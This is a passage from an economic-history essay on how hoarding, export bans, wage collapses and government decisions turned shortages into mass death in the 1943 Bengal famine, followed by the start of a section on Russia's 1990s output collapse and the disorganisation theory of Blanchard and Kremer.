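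Older European famines don't show the same pattern. Ó Gráda studied two in France (1693–4 and 1709–10), the Irish famine of the 1840s and the Finnish famine of 1868. Using monthly prices, he found that price gaps between markets generally didn't close more slowly during these famines than in normal times, and that prices in different places often moved together more closely. The seasonal pattern of prices also didn't suggest that farmers and merchants had held back too much grain early in the year. In *Making Famine History* (2007), he suggests that politics explains the contrast, since Bangladesh was recovering from civil war and Bengal in 1943 faced invasion.

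These results show that European grain markets worked as well as usual during the four famines, which still killed about three million people in total. All four began with severe crop failures, and even a market that works as well as usual doesn't provide food to people who have nothing to exchange for it.

### Precautionary buying

Households hoard too, often with no thought of profit. A family that fears a shortage buys an extra bag of rice because running out would be far worse than having some left over.

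Suppose the supply is fixed and every household tries to buy 5% more food than it otherwise would, which is a day and a half's worth in a month. The price has to rise until they give up. With an elasticity of −0.25, that takes a rise of about 20%, which is 5 divided by 0.25 (the formula gives 21.6%). If households want an extra six days' worth, the price doubles.

Households can't all build up a reserve unless somebody eats less in the meantime. A labourer who spends all of a fixed wage on rice can buy about 18% less after the smaller of these price rises. A rising price can also frighten more families into buying. One family's extra bag would have made no visible difference, so the harm passes the third test for an emergent failure.

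The world rice crisis of 2008 provides some evidence on why people hoard. India restricted its exports and the price of rice shot up. In *Hoard Behavior and Commodity Bubbles*, Hong, de Paula and Singh (2015) found from American supermarket scanner data that even households with no plans to resell rice hoarded it. Hong and colleagues (2023) later estimated that precaution explained more of the hoarding than speculation did. Speculation still mattered, because shops were slow to raise their prices and customers could see the increase coming. American shoppers were in little danger of famine, so people evidently don't need to be close to starvation to start hoarding. The data can't show how much poor families hoard, and many of them lack the cash to do it.

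### When everyone sells at once

Poor people are also hurt when many of them have to sell the same thing, such as their labour. In Bangladesh in 1974, floods reduced farm work while rice prices were rising. Ravallion estimates that if wages had kept adjusting to prices as usual, a day's pay would have bought almost twice as much rice in the worst months of the famine.

Ravallion raises the possibility that the famine weakened an arrangement in which village workers keep the wage up by refusing to undercut one another. A hungry worker has much more to gain by accepting less, and migrants from flooded areas were never part of the arrangement. As each person accepts a little less, the wage falls for everyone. This would explain why wages fell in the famine after holding up through ordinary seasons of unemployment.

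Herders face a similar problem in a drought. Suppose a family needs 10 sacks of grain and a goat is worth 2 sacks, so the family sells 5 goats. If every family nearby does the same and the price of a goat halves, each has to sell 10. Some will sell sooner because they expect the price to keep falling. Ravallion reports such collapses in livestock prices in several African famines.

Village arrangements for lending and mutual help tend to fail at the same time, even when nobody makes a mistake. Neighbours can support a household that loses its crop, but they have little to spare when everyone has lost theirs.

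### Export bans

Export bans can prevent merchants from moving food to where it is needed. Suppose two regions, A and B, each harvest 110 units in a good year and 90 in a bad one, and one has a good year whenever the other has a bad one. With open borders, the region with the good harvest sells 10 units to the other, so each has 100. But a region that wants cheap food at home can forbid exports in its good years. The table shows how much food A has under each combination of policies.

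| Who bans exports in good years | A's food in a good year | A's food in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Only A | 110 | 100 |
| Only B | 100 | 90 |
| Both | 110 | 90 |

Whatever B does, A has 10 more units of food in its good years if it bans exports, and B has the same incentive. When both ban exports, the price in each region alternates between 0.68 and 1.52 instead of staying at 1. The average amount of food is still 100 units, so the bans cause a loss only because a bad year harms hungry people more than a good year helps them. The table also leaves out money. A's consumers gain from the ban, but its farmers lose the higher price they could have got in B.

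Countries do much the same when world prices jump. Exporters tax or ban exports, and importers cut their tariffs. Suppose every country tries to keep its own price 20% below the world price. The supply of grain hasn't changed, so domestic prices must stay where they were to keep consumption within that supply, and the world price ends up 25% higher. A small country acting alone could have protected its consumers this way, but the policy protects nobody when every country adopts it. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, call this a collective action problem.

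Martin and Anderson estimate that such policies caused 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and 30% of the rise in wheat prices. These percentages are approximate because their simple method assumes that farmers couldn't grow more in the time available, that consumers everywhere respond equally to prices, and that nobody switches between grains. Anderson, Ivanic and Martin (2013) also found, in *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation and Poverty*, that the policies of 2008 substantially raised world prices, including those of maize and oilseeds.

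Industrial countries interfered with prices much less in 2006–08 than they had in 1972–74. That helped the wheat market somewhat, but countries that don't class themselves as developing eat only 3% of the world's rice, so their restraint had little effect on rice prices.

Governments soon repeated the pattern. In the summer of 2010, after drought and wildfires, Russia announced that it would suspend wheat exports. *Export restrictions and food market instability* (Anderson, Martin and Nelgen, 2010) reports that the world wheat price rose by more than half, and that Ukraine, Belarus, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan then restricted or banned their own exports.

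Export bans can be emergent failures even though each is a deliberate government policy. A government that wants cheaper bread at home usually doesn't intend to starve anyone abroad, and a ban by one small exporter does little harm on its own. A ban by a very large exporter could cause serious harm even if no other country copied it, and in that case it would fail the third test.

Trade can also break down inside a country. *Hunger and Public Action* (Drèze and Sen, 1989) compares maize prices in two African countries during droughts in the early 1980s. In Botswana, the average price of maize meal rose by about a third, but price differences between towns narrowed slightly. In Kenya, the average price of maize nearly doubled and the spread between markets grew almost sixfold. Rice prices in different districts of Bangladesh also moved far apart in late 1974. Ravallion attributes this to high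 transport costs, risks that carriers couldn't insure against, and policies that deliberately kept food in better-off areas.

Still, a poor region sometimes has good reason to close its border. Trade helps in the two-region example because both regions can pay, but if people elsewhere have more money, free trade can carry food out of a region where people are starving. Bowbrick argues that Britain should have banned grain exports from Ireland in the 1840s while importing large amounts. Ravallion (1986) points out in *Market Responses to Anti-Hunger Policies* that food aid can also do more good behind a trade barrier, because the extra supply then lowers the local price instead of going to richer buyers elsewhere.

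### Why uneven rations kill more people

Withholding rice for a few months or trapping it behind a border may not change the average amount of food. More people can still die, because the risk of death rises faster and faster as food intake falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of dying during a crisis is 1% on a full ration, 3% on three quarters of a ration and 15% on half. A million people have enough food for three quarters of a ration each. If they share it equally, 30,000 people die. If half get full rations and the others get half rations, the average risk is 8% and 80,000 die.

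Uneven intake over time does similar damage. A month of full meals doesn't make up for a month of near-starvation, even if the person eats as much in total as they would in two months on three-quarter rations.

The effect of unstable prices is less obvious. Someone with a fixed income $m$, all of it spent on food at price $p$, eats $x=m/p$. When the price doubles from 1 to 2, the person loses half a ration, but when it rises again from 2 to 3, the loss is only a sixth of a ration. Price swings therefore raise the average amount of food that the person can buy, compared with a steady price at the same average. They increase deaths only if the risk rises steeply enough to outweigh this. If $s(x)$ is the chance of survival, Ravallion's condition is

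$$-\frac{x\,s''(x)}{s'(x)}>2.$$

The invented risks are steep enough that a varying price is more dangerous than a steady one with the same average. If the price is 1 half the time and 2 the other half, the person alternates between full and half rations, and the average risk is 8%. At a steady price of 1.5, the person gets two thirds of a ration, and the risk is at most 7% as long as it rises faster at lower intakes.

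Ravallion estimated the link between prices and deaths for the 1974 famine and for a famine in South India in 1877. In his simulations, steadier prices with the same average would have reduced deaths in both. Mabbs-Zeno's review of Ravallion's book, *An Equation for Starvation* (1987), puts the reduction at about a third of the famine deaths. Mabbs-Zeno warns against applying the results too widely, because markets probably matter more for food in the Indian subcontinent than in other places that have had famines since the Second World War.

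Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, has unusually good records because medical researchers happened to be counting deaths there. Ravallion compared monthly deaths in 1974–76 with the amount of rice that a farm wage bought. Over the full period, halving that amount was associated with about 46% more deaths. Excluding the famine months, the figure was about 22%, and the link could not be confidently distinguished from chance. This fits the idea that lost income kills mainly people who are already struggling to survive, although disease and flooding could also have contributed.

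High prices in a real shortage can increase the number of deaths, contrary to Bowbrick's claim that they only ensure that the poor die instead of the rich. In the example, moving food from someone on a half ration to someone on a full one causes more deaths than it prevents.

His claim is more plausible when food is extremely scarce, because below some level a little extra food no longer keeps anyone alive. Equal shares would have killed all ten labourers in the earlier example, while unequal shares could have saved six. Ravallion suggests, as little more than a conjecture, that families in famines may sometimes face this choice between equal and unequal shares, and that it may help explain the high death rates among children and the elderly.

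A small shock can also do great damage after people's food intake has been falling for years. Poor people in Bangladesh had been eating less and less for a decade or more before the 1974 famine. Hunger makes recovery harder because people who eat too little can't work as much, so they earn less and eat even less. Ravallion describes a model in which a household recovers fully from a moderate loss of food but sinks towards starvation after a slightly larger one. He finds the theory compelling but knows of no study that has tested for such a threshold.

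Food shortages lead to very different outcomes. In 1983–84, food production was 11% below its level a few years earlier in Ethiopia and 13% below in Sudan, and both countries had severe famines. Food production fell by around 40% in Cape Verde and Zimbabwe over the same period, yet neither had a famine and their death rates fell. Effective public relief could explain this difference without any hidden threshold.

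## Was the Bengal famine of 1943 caused by markets, the harvest or the government?

Bengal had no such relief in 1943, and it had little food to spare even in a normal year. Ó Gráda calculates in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* (2010) that its usual rice crop of about 9 million tons provided roughly a pound a day, or less than 2,000 calories, for each adult man or his equivalent. In such a poor province, a bad harvest, hoarding or bad policy could each have caused a famine. Bengal had at least some of all three, and historians still disagree about how much each contributed.

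### The course of the famine

Japanese forces took Rangoon in March 1942, which cut off Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. These had been a small part of Bengal's food, but Ceylon and other parts of India had also relied on Burma and now needed rice from elsewhere. Bengal had just had a good winter crop and, according to Bowbrick, exported some of the surplus. Officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, to deny supplies to an invading army. Moving food became more expensive, and many fishermen and boatmen lost their livelihoods. That year the Indian provinces also stopped exporting cereals to one another, with the central government's consent.

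Calcutta produced more than half of India's war-related output. In August 1942 the Bengal government promised to do all it could to keep the city supplied with food at reasonable prices. Sen reports that schemes guaranteed food to about 790,000 employees of private firms and another 300,000 who worked for the government, the railways, the port and the city.

On 16 October 1942 a cyclone hit western Bengal. Wind, floods and three tidal waves killed 14,500 people and 190,000 cattle, and a fungal disease then spread through the sodden rice. Official figures put the winter crop, which usually supplied nearly three quarters of Bengal's rice, 17% below the average of the previous four years. Wartime censors suppressed details of the storm for fear of helping the Japanese, and the news took almost two weeks to reach a senior minister in Bengal's own government.

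Rice prices, already rising, now jumped. From December the government tried three schemes to buy rice for Calcutta at controlled prices, and seized stocks from mills and warehouses around the city. The schemes worked badly. On 11 March 1943 the government suddenly dropped its control of wholesale prices and began buying in the districts at market prices. Sen collected the following wholesale prices from a trade journal. A maund is about 37 kilograms.

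| Date | Price of rice in Calcutta (rupees a maund) |
|---|---|
| 19 December 1941 | 7.00–7.25 |
| 13 November 1942 | 9.25–9.75 |
| 11 December 1942 | 13–14 |
| 12 March 1943 | 21 |
| 21 May 1943 | 30–31 |
| 20 August 1943 | 37 |

On 20 August the government brought back price controls, with a maximum of Rs 30. Many dealers closed because they could no longer find rice to sell legally without a loss. The black-market price reached Rs 40 in Calcutta and eventually Rs 80 in parts of east Bengal.

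District officials reported people going without food as early as February 1943, and by June they were reporting deaths in the streets. In July, starving people from the countryside filled Calcutta. The relief kitchens there all served meals at the same hour so that nobody could eat twice. In October, relief organisations disposed of 3,363 bodies. The government never formally declared a famine. A declaration would have obliged it to issue the rations laid down in the Famine Code, a set of relief rules from 1883, and the governor admitted that it didn't have the food.

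The worst of the starvation ended late in the year, when the army began distributing grain and farmers brought in an excellent winter harvest. Bengal's 1943 rice crop was the largest in its history. Output therefore recovered within about a year, as the recoverable-loss view would predict, but the deaths could not be reversed.

### How many people died?

Published estimates of the death toll in Bengal range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated about 1.5 million. W. R. Aykroyd, the member mainly responsible for that figure, later thought it too low because it took little account of people who died by the roadside, but not as far too low as critics who favored three or four million believed. Sen argues that the Commission's own method leads to about three million. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (Siegel, 2018) gives 3.5 million.

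The range is so wide mainly because the records are poor. Many deaths were never registered, so any estimate of excess deaths depends on a guess at how many are missing. A million registered excess deaths would imply 1.5 million in total if two in three deaths were registered, and two million if only half were. The 1941 census, which should provide the baseline population, is also unreliable, because Hindus and Muslims both exaggerated their numbers. The choice of period matters too, since the death rate stayed high through much of 1944.

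Before the famine, the death rate in 24 of Bengal's administrative divisions averaged about 21 per thousand a year. At that rate, a population of 60 million would have had about 1.3 million deaths in a normal year. The famine therefore added more than a year's worth of deaths by the Commission's estimate, and more than two years' worth by Sen's.

Bowbrick estimates that hunger and epidemics each killed perhaps 1.5 million people. He also thinks that as many people died between November 1943 and July 1944 as in the months before. By that later period, epidemics had replaced starvation as the main cause of death. Most of the people who died in the epidemics would presumably have lived longer without the famine, so their deaths count as excess deaths.

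### Was there enough rice?

The labourers and fishermen who starved could buy far less rice in 1943 than before. There are three main possible explanations for what happened to the rice they would normally have eaten: the harvest was too small, other people ate more than usual, or somebody stored the rice.

Sen thinks the harvest explains little. He measures the 1943 food supply by adding up the winter crop of December 1942, the spring and autumn crops of 1943, and net imports. On official figures, the total was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above 1941, when there was no famine. He makes several corrections, most of which count against his argument. Including wheat reduces the margin over 1941 to 11%. Allowing for population growth of 1% a year reduces it to 9% per head, and leaving out the extra grain that arrived in the last quarter of 1943 reduces it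 to 7%.

This is weaker evidence against food availability decline than it looks, because 1941 is a poor standard of comparison. The winter crop of December 1940 had been very small, and Bowbrick points out that 1941 had shortages and isolated outbreaks of famine, which officials contained with relief measures. A supply slightly better than that of 1941 doesn't show that Bengal had enough food, especially with Burma under Japanese occupation.

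The crop statistics are a bigger problem. Statisticians had criticised them for years, and even a small error could change the result. If the winter crop provided about two thirds of the food for 1943, and the true crop was a tenth smaller than the official figure, the 7% lead over 1941 disappears. Rice traders at the time generally believed that the Department of Agriculture had overestimated the crop, and they made a lot of money by investing on that assumption.

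The harvest may have been worse than it first appeared, because the full damage from the fungus became clear only after farmers had gathered the crop, and some of the rice may have rotted later. The plant pathologist S. Y. Padmanabhan claimed that the scientific literature recorded no other plant epidemic as devastating. The historian Mark Tauger also thinks the harvest mattered most. He treats the Bengal famine as part of a wider Indian food crisis that began with major crop failures in 1942 and worsened because of the war.

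Nobody knows how much old rice Bengal had in store at the start of 1943 either. The Famine Inquiry Commission guessed that there was six weeks' supply, which it considered low. One of its members, M. Afzal Hussain, thought that any real surplus had disappeared years earlier. Sen answers that the total supply over 1942 and 1943 was higher than in any other two-year period in his figures, which one would hardly expect if stocks had been running down. His answer is reasonable, but it depends on the same crop estimates.

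Officials' estimates of the shortage varied widely. In February 1943 Bengal's agriculture minister announced that the province had produced 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million, a gap of 2.4 million tons. In October the governor put the shortage at 655,000 tons. Within days the viceroy had raised that figure on the advice of a leading rice merchant, who thought the shortage was a million tons. Ó Gráda concludes that the shortage was real but that its size is impossible to determine. He thinks Bengal might have coped in peacetime with a gap of a million tons, roughly a ninth of a normal crop.

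Land sales also suggest a general shortage. Bengalis made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and about 23% of families in one survey had to sell or mortgage some of their rice land. If only landless people had been short of rice, so many farmers shouldn't have needed to give up their fields. But Sen mentions another possible reason, which could explain some of the sales even if the harvest was good. Many peasants were tempted by the high prices after the winter harvest, sold more rice than they could spare, and then had to buy some back at much higher prices.

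Local harvests do not easily explain where people died. Official forecasts put the 1942 winter crop down by more than half in several divisions, mostly in the west and north, but nearly two thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east. When Ó Gráda compared 24 divisions statistically, the fall in farm output explained almost none of the variation in how much death rates rose, while population density explained much more. The comparison is small and its data are poor, but it is consistent with a famine in which people's access to food depended on more than the local crop. Eastern Bengal usually had to bring in rice, so a crop failure in the west could have starved people in the east once trade broke down.

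The Wire reports that Vimal Mishra and colleagues (2019) estimated soil moisture during six major famines in the subcontinent between 1873 and 1943, and found that drought was largely to blame for all of them except Bengal's. The Business Standard's *The politically induced famine of Bengal in 1943* reports that rainfall in the famine area was 3% to 15% above average from June to September. Mishra and colleagues blame British policy for the Bengal famine, a verdict repeated in the headline of IIT Gandhinagar's *Complete Failure Of British Policy Caused 1943 Bengal Famine, Not Drought* (2019).

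The finding about drought is believable, but it doesn't rule out a failed harvest, because a method that detects drought can't detect a crop ruined by too much water. The historians who blame the harvest point to a cyclone, floods and a fungus, all of which are compatible with wet soil. In the autumn of 1942, rainfall was above average across much of west Bengal and extremely high at six of 91 weather stations.

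The second possibility, that other people ate the missing rice, can't explain much of the famine. Bowbrick asks how good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could have raised the price of grain for 50 million people. A rough calculation supports him. If the million or so employees in the Calcutta schemes had three dependants each, and all four million people ate a quarter more, the extra food would have equalled the usual rations of one million people, or under 2% of the province's food. With the price elasticity of −0.25 used in the earlier examples, that would have raised the price by about 7%. The price rose far more than that, even after allowing for general inflation. So unless the harvest was much worse than the official figures show, somebody must have been keeping rice off the market.

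### The search for hoarded rice

Sen argues that farmers and traders held back much more of the winter crop than usual, which turned a moderate shortfall in the harvest into an exceptional shortfall in the market. Holding rice was an easy way to make money, because its price had more than doubled in a year, while the market interest rate in Calcutta was about 7%. Visible hunger and the government's failed purchasing schemes also gave people reason to expect higher prices.

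The authorities had the same suspicion and searched for the rice. H. S. Suhrawardy, who became Bengal's minister for food supplies in the spring of 1943, publicly insisted that the province had enough food and wanted officials to repeat this "ad nauseam". On 7 June he launched a food drive in the countryside, with local committees and 30,000 temporary workers. Most places reported a deficit. Critics complained that he had left out Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah, so 2,850 officers searched 250,000 homes and businesses there on 7 and 8 August. They found about a month's food for the city, including the stocks of the government and large employers.

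The central government's Food Department concluded in a confidential memorandum that the drives had achieved very little. The rural search had found just over 300,000 tons of rice, and the Bengal government said that hardly any was surplus. All the rice found would have lasted the province about twelve days at normal consumption.

Ó Gráda takes this as evidence against massive hoards. It is good evidence against large ones, but the search can't have found all the rice. The autumn crop was about two months away, and even at two thirds of normal consumption the province would have eaten about a million tons before then. Imports were far too small to make up the difference, so much of the rice must have been in small household stores that the searchers missed or ignored. They could easily also have missed some extra rice that families kept back as a precaution. Bowbrick notes that only about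 a million of Bengal's 7.5 million farming families had enough land to live on. If each of those families had kept back five maunds more than usual, the market would have lost about 180,000 tons, although no family would have had a suspicious amount.

Surprisingly few prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering involved rice. In July 1943 the authorities brought 622, of which 130 concerned flour, 115 sugar and only 43 rice. They had a political motive to pursue the biggest grain traders, who were mostly Hindu, because Suhrawardy belonged to the Muslim League. The government had dropped its price controls on rice in March, which may have left fewer offences to prosecute, but the share was still low in December, after controls had returned, when only 15 of 168 prosecutions in Calcutta concerned rice.

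The price after the next harvest is another test for hoarding, like the one Bowbrick used for Bangladesh. If there had been huge hoards, their sale once the excellent crop arrived should have made rice unusually cheap. The price in Calcutta did fall steeply, to about Rs 16 by mid-January 1944. But rice had cost a little over Rs 6 in early 1942, and other prices had roughly doubled since then, so its real price had only returned to about its old level. Ó Gráda takes this as further evidence against large hoards. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as he also notes, government purchases may have supported the price, and families that had just survived a famine probably wanted to keep more rice at home.

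Bowbrick points out that rice a merchant buys in January and sells in September still feeds people during the famine year. Storage adds to the year's shortage only if the rice is still there when the next crop comes in. He argues that merchants imported all the rice they could and sold their stocks during 1943, while prices kept rising. He thinks most of the panic hoarding by farmers and consumers happened in 1942, after the fall of Burma, which would have left Bengal with more rice for 1943. He is probably right that traders didn't remove a large part of the year's food. But when merchants save rice for September, labourers who have no money in May can starve. The high prices also transferred a great deal of land and property from the poor to the rich.

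The government helped push up rice prices. Early in 1943, officials bought rice in the districts, for part of that time with no price limit, but obtained only 23,000 tons. Asok Mitra, a later critic, said that if anyone was hoarding on a scale that could cause a famine, it was the central and provincial governments and their agents.

Sen and Bowbrick draw opposite lessons from the government's mistakes. According to Sen, the government estimated the total food supply fairly well but missed the famine because it was preoccupied with that total. It saw no catastrophic gap and failed to notice that labourers could no longer afford to eat. Bowbrick says that officials underestimated a real shortage because they blamed speculators, inflation and hoarding, much as Sen later did. Bowbrick (2020) also accuses Sen of systematically misrepresenting the evidence and claims that nobody has tried to answer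 his criticisms. Osmani had answered his reading of the theory in 1993, though not his charges about the facts.

Their accounts of the officials are easier to reconcile than their theories. The officials judged the total food supply to be nearly adequate and concluded that hoarders must be to blame for any hunger. Either a wrong figure for the total or a wrong idea of how people starve could have led them to that conclusion.

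### Closed borders inside India

Bengal could have made up part of the shortage with rice from the rest of India. In late 1942 the central government in Delhi planned for other provinces to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in the year from December, about 4% of Bengal's annual needs. Bengal received 44,000 tons in the first seven months.

That small percentage mattered a lot. At an even pace, about 216,000 tons should have arrived by the end of June, so about 172,000 tons were missing. That was enough to give two and a half million people a pound of rice a day from July to November, if it had gone to people who couldn't afford food.

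The provinces had the same incentives as the two regions in the earlier example. Panic buying from Bengal put pressure on Bihar's markets in late 1942, so Bihar's governor banned food exports without a permit. He told the viceroy that he agreed with Adam Smith in principle but would accept complete control in a crisis. In early June 1943, a maund of rice cost about Rs 30 in one Bengali market, Rs 18 in Purnea in Bihar, less than Rs 13 in Bareilly in northern India and just over Rs 6 in Larkana in Sind. Gaps this wide show that trade between the provinces had broken down.

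Delhi briefly reopened some of the borders in mid-May, when it ordered free trade in the eastern region. Rice moved into Bengal until prices in Bihar and Orissa rose sharply, and Delhi abandoned the policy in July. The neighbouring governments reasonably feared hunger and unrest at home, since India as a whole was short of rice without imports from Burma. But they also found it convenient to believe that Bengal had plenty. At a food conference in Delhi in early July, Suhrawardy warned that Bengal was in the grip of a very great famine. The other provinces' representatives applauded a delegate who said that people were starving there only because of hoarding.

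Trade broke down within Bengal too. In the second half of 1943, rice became far more expensive in the east than in the west, partly because the war had disrupted transport. Ó Gráda considers this a genuine market failure, but a different kind from the speculation Sen described. Merchants who might have moved the rice lacked boats, faced trade controls and risked having their stocks confiscated.

### The War Cabinet's refusals

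Only London could release enough ships for large imports from overseas. In December 1942 Delhi asked for ships to carry an extra 600,000 tons of wheat to India. The following month London agreed to only a small part of this, and Delhi seems to have accepted the answer calmly. Ten days later the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, wrote that he had told Bengal's premier to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". In March he still reported that the food situation in India as a whole had much improved.

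By mid-July Linlithgow was demanding imports as a matter of extreme urgency. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, took the request to Churchill's War Cabinet on 31 July. The cabinet held that hoarding, not a physical shortage, had caused the crisis. It offered no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Colombo for instructions, and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley.

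In early September the minister for war transport told Amery that he didn't have enough ships even for the military operations the cabinet had approved. General Auchinleck, who commanded the forces in India, told London that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. But on 24 September the cabinet decided that it couldn't divert ships to bring grain to India before the next harvest there.

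Amery wrote in his diary that, from the point of view of the war, Churchill might be right that the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" mattered less than that of "sturdy Greeks". When Amery made a last plea for ships in November, Churchill began by complaining that Indians were breeding like rabbits.

Madhusree Mukerjee emphasises Churchill's personal responsibility in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010). The cabinet's defenders usually argue that ships were scarce during the war, and Tauger disputes that the British government was indifferent to the suffering. Churchill's remarks make it harder to believe that the cabinet gave Indian lives much weight when it allocated the ships it had, though they don't prove that a kinder prime minister would have found ships to send food. Ó Gráda judges that the famine resulted mainly from a lack of political will to divert food from the war effort.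 *The 1943 Bengal Famine* (Gupta, 2025) likewise calls the famine a product of catastrophic colonial mismanagement.

In July the cabinet could still cite the hoarding theory, which Delhi and Calcutta had been promoting for months. On 7 September Linlithgow sent Amery the memorandum describing how little the food drives had found. By the decision on 24 September, Amery at least had good evidence against the theory. But ships that left in late September might have arrived too late for many of the starving, so the earlier refusals probably caused more deaths than the September decision.

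Sen and Bowbrick agree that extra food would have helped whatever caused the famine, so the cabinet didn't need to settle the dispute over the harvest before sending it. Even if Bengal had enough rice but it wasn't reaching the hungry, imports would have supplied relief kitchens and persuaded anyone hoarding rice to sell.

### Which parts were emergent?

Nobody seems to have wanted a famine in Bengal, so it meets the first test for an emergent failure. Most of the acts that contributed to it also made sense to the people responsible, given what they knew and wanted, which is all the second test requires. The third test is harder to apply because it depends on how much harm each act would have done if everyone else had behaved as usual.

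Farmers and households that kept a little extra rice pass all three tests, although nobody knows how much difference they made. So do employers, such as those in Bolpur, who kept paying customary wages while rice prices soared. The provincial export bans also pass, at least at first. Bihar's ban would have mattered much less if the other provinces had kept selling to Bengal. But Delhi could overrule the provinces, and after it gave up on free trade in July, the closed borders were partly its own decision.

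Some of the government's larger policies would also have done limited harm on their own. Delhi paid for much of the war by printing money, which pushed up prices throughout India. In Kanpur, Ahmedabad and Lahore, workers' cost of living more than doubled between January 1942 and January 1944 without a famine on Bengal's scale, so inflation alone probably wasn't enough to cause one. Feeding Calcutta first would have raised the price of rice only slightly in an ordinary year. The seizure of boats comes closest to failing the third test, because it deprived fishermen and boatmen of their living whatever anyone else did, but it couldn't have starved the whole province.

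The famine therefore probably began as an emergent failure, set off by the cyclone and the fungus, but it wasn't mainly a failure of markets. Governments were responsible for most of the acts that combined to cause it, including export bans, war spending, the removal of boats and the priority given to Calcutta. The evidence that merchants caused it by speculating is much weaker.

The refusals to provide ships don't fit the tests well, because the tests cover how a harm arises but not the choices of people who know about a harm in progress and could reduce it. The refusals technically pass the third test, since a decision not to send grain to Bengal would have hurt hardly anyone in an ordinary year.

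By mid-July 1943 the responsible minister in Calcutta had called the crisis a famine and the viceroy was demanding imports. By the end of the month Amery had put the case to the War Cabinet. The worst of the starvation came after that, and the worst of the epidemics later still, so most of the victims were probably still alive when officials in Calcutta, Delhi and London had to decide what to do about rice, borders and ships. However the famine began, those decisions were a major reason it killed so many people.

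## What happened to Russia's economy and death rate in the 1990s?

Russia's crisis began with reforms that many people hoped would make the country richer. Unlike in Bengal, there was no famine, and the extra deaths came over many years, mostly among working-age adults.

Under Soviet central planning, officials told each factory what to make, where to get its materials and who should receive its products. They also set most prices. The planners were already losing control when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and in January 1992 the Russian government freed most prices. Russians had built up a lot of money that they couldn't spend in half-empty shops, so prices rose about 26-fold during 1992. This wiped out most people's savings. Firms ran short of cash, and many paid their workers months late or in goods. In August 1998 the government devalued the rouble and defaulted on part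 of its debt, which set off a second crisis.

By then Russia's official output was more than 40% below its 1989 level. The official figures exaggerate the fall, because many businesses had moved into activities they didn't report. *Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) cites a study that tried to correct for this and still found a 35% drop across the former Soviet Union between 1989 and 1994. That is more than twice the fall in world output during the Great Depression. Soviet planners had favoured weapons and inefficient heavy industry, so some of the lost output was probably of little use to consumers.

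### When one missing input stops a factory

The fall was surprising because central planning had been so wasteful that ending it should have raised output. Blanchard and Kremer argue that planning had made firms depend on one another in ways that markets couldn't immediately handle. A factory often knew of only one supplier for a part, and the supplier knew of only one buyer. This did limited harm while planners could punish suppliers who failed to deliver. Once planners lost that power, firms had to bargain over every delivery.

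In one of their models, a state firm needs $n$ inputs, each from a different supplier. It makes $n$ units of output if all the inputs arrive and nothing if one is missing. Each supplier could instead sell privately, for an amount that only the supplier knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\bar c$. The firm offers everyone the same price $p$. If $p$ is below $\bar c$, each supplier accepts with probability $p/\bar c$, and the chance that they all accept is

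$$\left(\frac{p}{\bar c}\right)^n.$$

The chance that every supplier stays shrinks quickly as the number of suppliers grows. If each of 20 suppliers independently has a 95% chance of staying, the chance that all of them stay is only 36%.

The firm could keep more suppliers by paying more, but then it would earn less on every input. Its most profitable price is the lower of $n/(n+1)$ and $\bar c$. For 20 suppliers, $n/(n+1)$ is about 0.95. If the best possible private offer is 1, which is also what an input is worth in the factory, nobody has a better use for any of the inputs, yet the factory stands idle more than 60% of the time.

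Private sales make up for part of the loss. With four suppliers and $\bar c=1$, total output, including private output, is 75% of what it could be. It returns to its old level only when the best private offers reach about 2. Total output therefore falls at first as private offers improve, and rises later. The model overstates the damage in one respect, because a growing private sector also creates new suppliers for the factory.

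Long production chains have a related problem. Suppose a part is worthless until the last firm in the chain finishes the product, and each firm has to do its work before it can bargain with the next one. If every pair splits the proceeds equally, the last firm pays half the final value for its part, the firm before it pays a quarter, and so on. After five such bargains the first firm gets 1/32 of the final value, or about 3%, and can't pay more than that for raw materials. A supplier with a private offer of 4% of the final value will take it, and the economy loses the other 96%. Contracts signed in advance would prevent this, but Russia's courts were too weak to enforce them reliably.

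Shortages of cash made breakdowns more likely. Blanchard and Kremer also consider key workers who must decide whether to leave before they know what their colleagues will do. In their example, the firm can pay each of them 1 if they all stay but only 0.2 if anyone leaves, and their outside offers range from 0 to 1.01. With two such workers, expected output per worker is 0.92. With three, it falls to 0.21, because each worker who fears that another will leave has a reason to leave too. If all three could see one another's decisions before making their own, expected output per worker would be about 0.98. A firm with plenty of cash could promise to pay them in full whatever happened, but few Russian firms had enough cash to do that.

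Some firms turned to barter. Marin and Schnitzer's *Disorganization and Financial Collapse* adds shortages of cash and credit to the model and studies 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997. It argues that goods can serve as a kind of hostage when creditors have no affordable way to make debtors pay.

Production in the West is at least as complex, but Western firms usually have other possible suppliers, enforceable contracts and access to credit. They also have long-standing relationships they don't want to spoil. A Russian supplier had less reason to keep supplying a state firm that might soon close.

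On this account, the collapse was largely an emergent failure. Suppliers were seeking better prices and did not intend to cause a depression, and one supplier's departure might have closed a factory but not an industry. Governments are still partly responsible, because they ended central planning before courts, credit and competing suppliers were ready to replace it.

### How much did disorganisation matter?

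If Blanchard and Kremer are right, output should have fallen furthest for goods that need many different inputs. They tested this on 159 goods in nine countries, mostly former Soviet republics, in the early 1990s. They scored each good's complexity from 0 to 1, depending on how many industries supplied its inputs and how evenly the purchases were divided among them. Bread scored 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94. Output fell by 46% on average. It fell by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points more for goods that were one standard deviation (0.16) more complex, depending on which other influences they took into account.

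This modestly supports the theory. The score is crude, since it rates logging as more complex than railway equipment and doesn't identify inputs that had only one supplier. Comparing goods also can't show how far disorganisation reduced the output of all of them.

Surveys provide more direct evidence. The table shows the percentage of Russian industrial firms that said each problem limited their production.

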